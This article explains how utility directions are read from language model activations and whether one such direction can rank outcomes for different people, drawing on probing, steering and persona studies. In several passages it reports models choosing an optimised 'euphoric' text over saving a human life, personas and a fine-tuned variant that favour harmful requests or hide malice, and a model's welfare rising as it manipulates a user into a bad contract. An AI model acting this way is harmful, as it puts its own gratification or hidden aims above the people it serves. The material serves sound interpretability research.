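# Can one linear utility direction represent different people's interests?

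## What is a utility direction, and how is one found inside a language model?

A utility direction is a set of weights that turns a language model's internal state into a score for an outcome, with higher scores for the outcomes the model more often chooses. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2025, researchers who wanted to know what the models themselves value showed that a very simple formula can read such scores from the internal states of some large models. One might also hope to use the scores to judge how well an outcome serves the people it affects, but this is difficult because people want different things.

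Ruth and Joseph are neighbours in their eighties, both unsteady on their feet, and each has to decide between staying at home and moving into a care home. Ruth has lived in her house for fifty years and dreads leaving it. Joseph has been lonely since his wife died and would welcome the company, and someone nearby at night. If a readout gives "staying at home" a score of 1.0 and "moving into care" a score of 0.2, the ranking is right for Ruth but wrong for Joseph. Swapping the scores does the reverse, and giving both options 0.6 would wrongly imply that neither person has a preference. One fixed score per option therefore can't represent both people's preferences. The score would have to vary with the person, and whether it can do so depends on where it comes from.

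### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out a method that several later studies have adopted. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to answer with one letter. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten with the outcomes in each order. If the model picks one outcome in 16 of the 20 answers, its choice frequency for that outcome is 80%.

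Swapping the order of the options matters because models sometimes answer "A" whichever option is listed first. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was offered 3,000 dollars or a car, it answered "A" in both orders, but its choice changed when the sum rose to 10,000 dollars or fell to 1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and they note that a utility fits the averaged data much better. Their interpretation is plausible for near ties like this one, but averaging would also improve the fit if the model merely favoured one letter on hard comparisons, so the evidence does not settle whether the habit expresses indifference.

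Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers gave each model 8,965 of them, about 7%. They started with random pairs and used the answers to fit provisional utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes so that those chosen more often get higher numbers. They then asked mostly about pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons so far, and fitted the utilities again after each batch.

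The fitting uses a model of choice named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as slightly different each time the question comes up, scattered in a bell curve around a mean μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then the probability that x happens to come out higher:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Let x be staying at home, with mean 1.0 and spread 0.6, and y moving into care, with mean 0.2 and spread 0.8. The means differ by 0.8, and the squared spreads under the root, 0.36 and 0.64, add up to 1, so the formula gives Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. The model should choose home in roughly 16 answers out of 20. If both spreads double, the same gap gives Φ(0.4), about 0.66, and the model should choose home only about 13 times. Fitting reverses this calculation.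 A computer adjusts the 1,000 unknowns, a mean and a variance for each outcome, until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler form that fixes every spread at 1, so only the means need to be found.

The predictions stay the same if we add 5 to every mean, or if we multiply every mean and every spread by the same factor. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit. A utility of 1.0 means that an outcome is better than one at 0.2, but not that it is good, and a 1.0 fitted to Ruth's choices can't be equated with a 1.0 fitted to Joseph's. *AI Wellbeing*, which studies what models treat as good or bad for themselves, adds the further measurement needed to set a zero.

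An outcome's utility also depends on what it replaces. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already treats cancer as cured, which may assign a low utility to news of a cure. "Moving into care" has the same problem, because its value depends on the health and household that the model assumes without stating them.

### How well one ranking fits a model's choices

A fit can look good only because it matches quirks in the data used to make it, so researchers fit on part of the data and check the predictions on the rest, called held-out data. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for the same procedure on random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

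They ran the procedure on 23 models, 18 of them open (anyone can download and inspect them) and five proprietary, and found that coherence was higher in more capable models. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. These scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the accuracy of the utility fit. A correlation, often written r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, two quantities rise together along a straight line. At 0, they have no linear relation, and at −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

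All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, but one ranking also predicts most of the choices newer models make. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fit on seven recent models in four areas (religions, animal species, countries and policies). Mean held-out accuracy was 94.4%, and no fit scored below 88.9%. The questions in three of the four areas are about numbers of lives saved, which may make many of the comparisons easy.

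The claim that coherence rises with scale has less support. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. Across 16 model set-ups, an average of only 59.5% of these seven-version sequences had no reversals. The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version, whether or not the models reasoned before answering.

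The test is strict in that a small dip anywhere fails the whole sequence, but lenient in that a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, with curves that hardly rose. The two sets of results are compatible because most randomly drawn pairs are far apart in utility and easy to predict, while the seven-step test depends on the order of neighbouring outcomes that are close in utility. Reversals were far more common for religion and personal freedom, where people's own values clash, than for outcomes about life and species. This is the result most relevant to the question of different people's interests. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models may be reproducing the contradictions in their training text.

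A model's utilities also depend on its task, although Mazeika and colleagues had found them stable when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same choices to make while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes held across these tasks, but the finer ranking within a subject often changed, so a fitted utility describes a model in a particular setting.

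### Reading utilities from activations

Everything so far uses only a model's answers, but the utility direction comes from the numbers the model computes internally. A model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for each word, usually thousands of them, called the activation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. Researchers fit the weights and the constant to predict some quantity. For example, if an activation had only three numbers, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), then weights of (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and a constant of −0.1 would give a score of 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.6.

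The list of weights is as long as the activation, so we can picture the weights as an arrow in the same space. Apart from the constant, the score measures how far the activation extends along that arrow. When researchers fit the probe to utilities, the arrow is the utility direction, which some papers call a preference vector.

Mazeika and colleagues gave a model the text of one outcome at a time and trained probes to predict the mean and variance of its utility. They then put those predictions into the Thurstone formula to predict the model's choice between any two outcomes. They tested three of Meta's open Llama models. In the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), the predictions were close to chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Later layers worked better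 than early ones. The reported figures are for the best layer of each model, which slightly overstates the probes' accuracy. The failure in the smallest model is partly to be expected, because the choices of weak models follow a single ranking less closely, which leaves less of a pattern for a probe to detect.

Newer models give similar results. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and fitted utilities to the choices. Their probes predicted the utilities of held-out tasks with a correlation of about 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Choosing a task is different from preferring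 a state of the world, so these results support the method more than they support any particular ranking from 2025.

### Why a readable score need not be a used one

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicts between instructions, points out that a model that produces two different outcomes must somehow encode the difference, so we should expect a probe to find a direction that separates them. The study also shows why a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a simpler classifier rather than with chance. Its best probe reached an accuracy of 0.97, but a classifier given only surface facts, such as the type of instruction, reached 0.80, so the probe added 17 percentage points.

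A probe meant to detect utility may instead be detecting subject matter. If a model dislikes harmful requests and enjoys maths, a probe that merely recognises those two topics will predict its choices rather well. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a text is about. Their probes on Gemma and Qwen outperformed it. They acknowledge that the encoder may also carry some evaluative information, so the difference in performance does not cleanly separate evaluation from description.

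Even a probe that beats such a baseline shows only that researchers can read the information from the activations. The model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers usually try steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues added their direction over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. On Gemma, a push of 6% of the typical activation size moved the share of choices for the favoured task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign of the push. A random direction of the same size had no effect. On Qwen, none of the methods they tried produced a comparable swing, even though the Qwen probe was more accurate, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction affects behaviour.

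There is also no single utility direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes two common methods, which can give different directions. One takes the direction from one group's average activation to the other's, and the other looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences on familiar tasks. When they removed one of their five sources of tasks and fitted again, the new direction was up to about 45 degrees from the old one. Directions that far apart are still very similar in a space of thousands of dimensions, but the change shows that the direction depends on which tasks are used.

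Utilities may also affect a model's behavior less than their name suggests. Zhou and Ackerman told models that if their essay, translation or other piece of work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the model was simply urged to try hard, judges preferred its work in 76.8% of comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The most likely explanation for both results is that these utilities partly predict what a model picks when asked to choose, but are little help in predicting which outcomes it will work for.

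### Whose utility?

The word "utility" doesn't specify whose choices the direction was fitted to. In the method above, they are the model's. The prompt is a question about what "you" would prefer, and the direction predicts the model's answers. If GPT-4o's answers favor old people staying at home, that is a fact about GPT-4o and doesn't depend on Ruth or Joseph.

What Joseph would choose is a different quantity, and measuring it requires his answers. Researchers sometimes substitute a persona, a character that a model plays because of a prompt or further training. Mazeika and colleagues did this with American politicians, telling the model who it was before asking the usual questions, and they list the use of models as stand-ins for people among the limitations of their work. A persona of Joseph gives the model's guess at what Joseph would choose, and only a comparison with the real Joseph's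 choices can show whether the guess is good.

Joseph's choice can also differ from his considered interests, meaning what he would want for himself if he were informed and had time to reflect. He might choose the care home in the week after a bad fall, then change his mind after visiting it and learning that a night-time carer could come to his house. Ruth might refuse to move because she pictures the institutions of her childhood. Or she might learn everything there is to know about her risk of falling and still want to stay in her own home, in which case her first choice matches her considered interest. A probe can be fitted to thousands of a model's answers, or to a person's answers, though these take longer to collect. There is no similar record of considered interests, because nobody has watched Ruth decide with all the facts and all the time she needs.

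## Can one direction rank the same outcomes differently for different people?

One direction can give Ruth and Joseph opposite rankings, but only if the model has already combined the person with the outcome in its activations. A linear probe uses the same weights for everyone, so any difference between people has to come from the activations.

### When the person cancels out

Suppose a model reads a description of a person p and then an outcome o, and let x(o, p) be its activation at the end of the text. The probe's score is

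s(o, p) = w · x(o, p) + c

where w is the list of weights, c is the constant and the dot stands for the weighted sum.

The simplest way for the person to enter is by addition. The activation is then one list that depends only on the outcome, plus another that depends only on the person:

x(o, p) = a(o) + b(p)

Joseph's preference between home and care is the difference between his two scores:

s(home, Joseph) − s(care, Joseph) = w·a(home) + w·b(Joseph) − w·a(care) − w·b(Joseph) = w·a(home) − w·a(care)

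Joseph has dropped out. Ruth drops out of her comparison in the same way, which leaves both of them with the same ranking. Information about the person can raise or lower all the scores together but can't change their order. Feeding the probe a separate list of facts about the person doesn't help either, because the weighted sum of those facts is the same for both outcomes. (A bilinear probe, which multiplies facts about the person by features of the outcome, avoids the problem.)

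Statistical models of choice follow the same rule. The manual for Stata, a statistics program, gives the example of choosing between a bus, a subway and a commuter train. Ticket prices differ between the options, but a traveller's age is the same for every option. The program therefore estimates a separate effect of age for each option except one, which serves as the reference. If the only options were home and care, it would estimate a single effect of age on choosing care over home.

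Rankings can differ when the effect of an outcome depends on the person, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose Ruth and Joseph care only about autonomy and safety. Staying at home offers 3 units of autonomy and 1 of safety, and moving into care offers 1 unit of autonomy and 3 of safety. Ruth weights autonomy at 0.6 and safety at 0.4, so home scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and care scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. Joseph's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, which give 1.6 for home and 2.4 for care.

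This calculation uses two sets of weights, and a probe has only one. But the model could do the weighting before the probe reads anything. Suppose the first number in the activation is already the outcome's autonomy times the person's weight on autonomy, and the second is the same product for safety. A probe with weights (1, 1) then only has to add them up:

| | Staying at home | Moving into care |
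|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 |
| Joseph | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.3 + 2.1 = 2.4 |

The same direction now puts home first for Ruth and care first for Joseph. Language models can compute products like these because their layers are nonlinear and the activation at the end of a text can depend on anything earlier in it. We can only find out by experiment whether a given model does so along the direction a probe has found.

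An additive person term would give Ruth and Joseph the same gap between their scores for home and care, so a difference in gaps indicates an interaction. Ruth's gap is +0.4 and Joseph's is −0.8. Different gaps don't guarantee different rankings, though. If Joseph's weights were 0.55 and 0.45, he would score home at 2.1 and care at 1.9, and would still prefer home, but by less than Ruth does. The interaction has to be strong enough to reverse the order, and in some of the experiments it wasn't.

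### Changing one sentence about a person

The main test comes from Gilg and colleagues, whose probes closely predicted Gemma's and Qwen's utilities for tasks. Their 6,000 tasks came from five collections, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They used 4,000 tasks to fit each probe, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it, with test utilities taken from a separate round of choices. The models had no persona prompt at this stage, so they played their default character, the helpful Assistant. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence on whether one direction can rank the same outcomes differently for different people.

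The researchers then put a sentence such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" in front of the tasks. For each task, they recorded the change in how often the model chose it and the change in the probe's score. On tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. A prompt with an additive effect would have raised the scores of a question about cheddar and a question about tax by the same amount.

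An earlier forum post on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes a stricter version. The experimenters measured the model's choices afresh under each prompt and fitted new utilities. These had a correlation of only 0.11 with the model's usual utilities, so the prompts had created rather different preferences. The original probe, applied to activations under the new prompts, predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63.

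Another experiment resembled the example of autonomy and safety. Each task, such as a maths problem about cheese, had two attributes, and the prompt said the model liked one and disliked the other, as in "You love cheese; you find math tedious" or the reverse. Across 48 such conditions, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88.

The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one version the person was "fascinated by TED talks on AI", and in the other they found such talks "painfully dull". Gilg and colleagues checked which of 50 tasks the probe singled out when they compared the two versions. On Gemma, the task that matched the edited sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons, and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. On Qwen it came first in 26 of 28. Because both versions mention TED talks, the probe's scores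 must have depended on whether the person liked them, and not only on matching words.

A text encoder might do some of this too. In the forum post, the baseline for detecting subject matter was an encoder with only 22 million parameters, which reached a correlation of 0.35 on topics left out of its training. After a commenter called the comparison unfair, the author tried an encoder with 8 billion parameters. It performed nearly as well as activations from Gemma before instruction training, which had reached 0.63. The later paper uses the stronger encoder. Under a prompt that told the model to lie, this encoder's scores for true and false statements also switched order, so a switch in order doesn't by itself prove that a model's internal evaluation has changed.

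The encoder did worse on a test with an evil persona. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied an answer to each, and read the probe at the end of the answer. When Gemma played the Assistant, harmful items scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on average. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. The encoder's gap shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but kept its sign. The reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe after the answer. When they read it after the request, and on Qwen in both positions, the gap narrowed without changing sign, as in the Joseph example with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, where the person affects the scores but not enough to change which option comes first.

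### Probing across seven personas

Gilg and colleagues also tested fuller characters. They tried 15 prompts, each a paragraph long, on 500 tasks, grouped the characters with similar tastes and chose from different groups. The final set had seven members:

- the default Assistant
- a mathematician
- a strategist who craves influence
- a contrarian
- a slacker
- an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences
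- an evil character called Damien Kross

The correlation between two members' utilities ranged from −0.27, for the slacker and the evil character, to 0.51, for the mathematician and the strategist.

Suppose we train a probe on the Assistant's choices and apply it while the model plays the strategist. A high correlation with the strategist's utilities could just mean that the strategist and the Assistant like the same tasks. The researchers therefore compared the probe's correlation with the correlation between the two personas' utilities. A probe that kept predicting the Assistant's tastes, whichever persona the model was playing, would roughly match that second correlation. We should expect roughly the same result in the additive case, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

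The evil character is the most informative case because its utilities correlated negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146). The Assistant's probe still predicted the evil character's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. If the scores and utilities follow bell curves, the Assistant's utilities would put a random pair of tasks in the evil character's order about 45% of the time, and the probe would do so about 58% of the time. The persona prompt therefore moved the probe's ranking toward the evil character's, but 58% is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

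Gilg and colleagues describe the baseline as a bound on what a persona-blind probe could achieve, which is slightly too strong. The probe predicts the Assistant's utilities imperfectly, and its errors might happen to agree with the evil character's tastes. Given the reported correlations, a probe whose ranking never changed could in principle reach about +0.37. That would take quite a coincidence, though, and an interaction is by far the most likely explanation. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six, all 42 combinations beat the baseline. In the cheese and biography tests, the scores also changed with the prompt while the tasks stayed the same.

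Steering on Gemma supports this. Under the other six personas, steering with the Assistant's direction still moved the share of choices for the favoured task from about 5% to about 95% on average.

The direction may measure how well a task fits the instructions in the prompt and have little to do with what the character likes. Gilg and colleagues reply that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of this explanation. The distinction matters a lot for claims about what models themselves value, but less for a readout meant to rank options for Joseph, since either quantity would work if it ranked them as he would.

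### How much carries over

Across the 42 combinations, the average correlation between a probe's predictions and the utilities of the persona being played was about 0.44. At that correlation, the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation in the utilities (0.44² ≈ 0.19) and, under the same bell-curve assumption, put a random pair of tasks in the right order about 65% of the time. Probes trained on the contrarian carried over best to other personas, although they predicted the contrarian's own utilities least accurately. Probes trained on the slacker carried over worst and predicted the slacker's own utilities most accurately.

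The probes' errors also consistently leaned toward the utilities of the persona they were trained on. Across 30 combinations that left out the Assistant, Gilg and colleagues found that the probes' predictions had an average correlation of 0.674 with the training persona's utilities and 0.43 with those of the persona being played. Tastes that the two personas share might explain some of the higher figure, so the researchers also calculated a partial correlation, which removes whatever the played persona's utilities can account for. It was 0.672, almost the same.

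This is the most serious limit on using one direction for many people. If the pattern held for real people, a direction fitted to Ruth's choices and then used for Joseph would give a ranking closer to Ruth's than to his. It would match Joseph's ranking better than a copy of Ruth's would, since all the combinations beat their baselines, but it would still favour Ruth's tastes where they disagree.

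The predictions showed no particular bias towards the Assistant's utilities, though one might have expected it if every persona were a mask over the same underlying character. After the researchers accounted for both the training persona and the played persona, the remaining part of the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's.

Training on several personas reduces the problem. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on personas left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. The post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports the same figures, plus 0.67 for three personas, so most of the improvement came before the fourth was added. The post used an older set of personas, including a practical man from Iowa and an aesthete who hates maths, and the test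 in the paper probably used them too.

In that older set, the Assistant's probe correlated at 0.74 with the Iowan's utilities and at −0.16 with a sadist's. A probe trained on a villain correlated at 0.68 with the same sadist's utilities. So it matters which personas a probe is trained on, as well as how many, and a probe may fail on people whose tastes are unlike any in its training data.

When Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of the seven personas, the probes' weights had little in common. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged 0.09 and reached at most 0.31. Gilg and colleagues warn against concluding that the personas use different features, because two very different sets of weights can give similar scores when the numbers in an activation tend to move together. How well each probe performs on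 other personas is better evidence of what the personas share.

The researchers found other directions in Gemma, at right angles to the original and to each other, that also followed changes of persona. Across 20 persona prompts, the second direction tracked the personas' utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. A third direction worked for personas with positive values and did badly on those that inverted the model's usual preferences. But only the first direction still predicted utilities well on topics left out of training, so the later ones were probably responding to particular subjects.

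Gemma's choices did not seem to depend on the first direction. When the researchers removed it while the model was running, at least 98% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Steering along a direction can therefore change a model's choices even if the model can normally make them without it.

All of these personas came from prompts. Gilg and colleagues also trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, using 1,485 examples. The new model chose the harmful option in 78% of pairs, and a probe trained on its activations scored 0.71 when predicting its utilities. The Assistant's probe scored −0.10 when predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 when predicting the Assistant's.

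In practice, neither probe worked on the other character. It is less clear whether they beat the baseline used for the prompted personas. The trained sadist ranked harmful requests highest and maths lowest, so its utilities probably correlated negatively with the Assistant's. A probe that ignored the persona would then also have given a negative correlation.

Training a character into the weights doesn't always have this effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, a probe trained on the standard version beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters, which had traits such as sarcasm, remorse or a love of poetry. It also beat the baseline for a variant trained to hide malice. That variant's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the standard model's, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25 with the variant's utilities. These figures use the best layer for each character,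 which slightly inflates the results. The failure on Qwen could be due to the training recipe, the model's size or its design, and one experiment isn't enough to tell which. Gilg and colleagues raise the possibility that smaller models represent different characters' preferences in a shared space because they have less capacity. If so, the sharing might weaken as models grow.

Gilg and colleagues have reworded their main claim. In the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, they describe the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the current version, they write that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The newer wording fits an average correlation of 0.44 much better.

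### Political personas

Gilg and colleagues also tested political views, which divide people more than a taste for cheese or maths does. They rewrote survey questions as first-person statements, put a Democrat or a Republican prompt before them, and compared the probe's scores for the two parties' positions. On Qwen, the ranking of the two positions reversed when the prompt changed. On Gemma, the gap between the scores was large under the Democrat prompt and close to zero under the Republican one.

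Gemma's direction therefore separated the two sides' statements for one kind of person but barely did so for the other. Yet Gemma, unlike Qwen, showed the clean reversal on harmful requests. Success on one kind of disagreement evidently does not reliably predict success on another, even within the same model.

*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) provides independent evidence of interaction. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones, and acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. They then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to disputed statements on topics such as election fraud, abortion and gun ownership. The morality probe does not measure utility, but the same algebra applies to it.

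The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial items under both personas, with one moderate drop, but their readings on disputed items differed between the personas. For actions that conservatives were expected to defend, the three morality probes gave median probabilities of "acceptable" between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one. Statements associated with liberals moved towards "untrue" and "unacceptable" under the conservative persona. If the persona's effect were additive, every statement would have moved the same distance in the same direction.

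Kozlowski and colleagues argue from this that we should stop thinking of personas as directions added to a fixed space. They also measured how concepts line up with one another. Without a persona prompt, where a word fell between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no relation to where it fell between "good" and "bad" (a correlation of 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words on the conservative side did (0.79). The researchers rebuilt both axes for each persona, so these correlations show that concepts move relative to one another. The test with fixed probes is the one directly relevant to a fixed utility direction.

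Their argument is compatible with steering by adding a persona's direction to the activations. The person's contribution cancels in a comparison of outcomes only if the activation at the probed layer is a plain sum of the person's and the outcome's contributions. If the direction is added at an early layer, later layers can still make it interact with the outcome before the probe reads the result. In their models, consistent differences between the personas appeared only in the second half of the layers.

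Role-play sometimes barely changes a probe's readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. The model played the characters convincingly, and a truth probe scored false statements the character would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, higher than false statements the character would have rejected. But the effect was small in absolute terms. On a scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, the statements the characters believed reached only 0.43 even after the model was further trained on in-character answers, and that training had raised their score by only 0.05.

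The most likely reason for the difference is that political questions are disputed in the text that models learn from, while the existence of the aether is not. Similarly, Kozlowski and colleagues found that their model rarely denied climate change, even when playing a conservative. The two studies also used different models and read the activations at different points in the prompt, which may explain part of the difference. If the first explanation is right, a persona will change a probe's ranking most easily where the training text already contains both rankings. Ruth's and Joseph's views on care homes are probably both well represented there, but the model might fluently play someone with an unusual wish while the probe's scores stay close to those for everyone else.

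Scores may also change as a conversation goes on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa, though this mostly doesn't happen with generic information. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. So a score for "moving into care" that fits Joseph after one message might not fit him after fifty, even if nothing about him has changed.

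### From an invented character to a real person

In the experiments by Gilg and colleagues, the model plays the slacker, and its choices in that role define the slacker's utilities. The probe predicts those utilities from the same model's activations. A high correlation therefore shows only that the model's internal state is consistent with its own portrayal of the slacker.

The prompts also supply much of the information about the characters' preferences. The mathematician's prompt states that the character would rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose, and the slacker's prompt lists the kinds of task that character likes and dislikes. A real person's description seldom includes such details. We know that Joseph is a lonely widower who is unsteady on his feet, but the model would have to infer from this what he thinks of care homes, and plenty of lonely widowers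 would refuse to move into one.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to facts of this kind in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its risk tolerance, and measured how far the model's choice between two answers moved. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, where each pair was the same model at an earlier and a later stage of training. For each pair, they calculated how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then tested whether that pattern predicted answers to new questions.

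They describe the effects as "predictable without being portable". In OLMo-3, the model with the clearest pattern, using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question predicted new answers better than using one multiplier for everything. Patterns from other models barely improved the predictions. When the prompts were reworded, fitting the pattern again worked better than rescaling the old one in all six pairs tested. Other changes had less effect, and the old pattern often remained useful when only the examples in the prompt changed. These were text-based measurements on small models, so they don't show that a utility direction would fail in the same way. But they are a reason to test any direction on several descriptions of the same person, since Joseph's interests don't depend on how someone phrases his biography.

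In a separate comparison with human surveys, Zhou and colleagues found that the version of a model that reacted more strongly to personas could match people's answers less well. That version had always had more training, so its responsiveness may not be the cause. Adjusting the models' overall confidence removed most of the difference, but it did not correct mistakes about which groups agreed more with a statement, because such an adjustment can make every answer more or less certain without changing the order of the groups.

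A probe would reproduce mistakes like these. If the model wrongly portrays a man like Joseph as wanting to stay at home, a probe that reads this portrayal perfectly will rank staying at home first. The persona tests would count that as a success, because the probe's score would match the choices of Joseph as the model portrays him.

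## Does a utility direction track what is good for a person or what the model itself prefers?

A direction fitted to a model's own choices tracks what the model prefers. Researchers have not yet shown that any direction measures how well a particular person's life is going. The model's preferences and the person's welfare are hard to tell apart because models usually choose outcomes that are good for people. The informative cases are those where the model would rather avoid something that is good for a person.

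Suppose Joseph can't sleep and spends an hour telling a chatbot how much he misses his wife. At one point he loses his temper and calls it a useless machine. By the end he feels better than he has in weeks. The conversation was good for Joseph, but a model choosing among conversations might rank this one near the bottom.

The model's activations could represent the conversation in several ways. A single general scale from bad to good would give it one score that combines the insult, the grief and the relief. Separate directions for the model's own situation and for other people's would give it two scores, one low and one high. Or the reading along one direction could depend on whom the text is about at that point, so that it is low at the insult and high when Joseph mentions feeling better. Only the last two arrangements could give Joseph a score of his own.

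### What counts as good for the model

*AI Wellbeing*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), rates conversations by how good or bad they are for the AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the study covered 56 models. According to the *CAIS Research Roundup*, the researchers measured which experiences a model prefers, how it describes its own state, and what it does next, such as ending a conversation when it has a tool to do so. On the resulting scale, zero separates good experiences from bad ones. Coding scores +0.70 and providing therapy +0.75. A conversation with a user in crisis scores −1.34, about the same as one with a user who threatens violence (−1.33).

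Joseph's night-time conversation could be labelled as therapy or as a crisis. The two labels would give it scores with opposite signs, although the label doesn't change how much the conversation helped him. The low score for crises may partly reflect the user's distress, but it doesn't measure whether the user was better off at the end.

The researchers also created "euphorics", texts and images optimised to be as attractive to a model as possible. In contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. A scale built from such choices can't also measure what is good for people.

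Researchers often call these states "functional welfare". *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing uses of the term. One refers to how a model internally represents its progress towards its goals, and the other to behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being with moral status. Both uses are about the model. If its task is to talk Joseph into signing a bad contract, its welfare in the goal-based sense goes up as he gets closer to signing.

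### One scale for what is good and what is true

The best evidence for a general scale comes from Lu, Song and Wang's *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked it to support or oppose each one. They then used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's answers. No other component they examined had a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative.

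The same direction also lined up with axes built from quite different judgments. When the model judged whether single words were positive or negative, the words' positions along the direction had a correlation of 0.964 with their positions along an axis built from that task. When the model checked statements about alphabetical order, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the equivalent correlation was 0.995. Lu and colleagues therefore call the direction the "valence-assent axis", where valence means how good or bad something is and assent means agreeing that something is true. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

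Steering along the axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When the researchers steered the model to agree that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, its output included the argument that "i" comes before "h".

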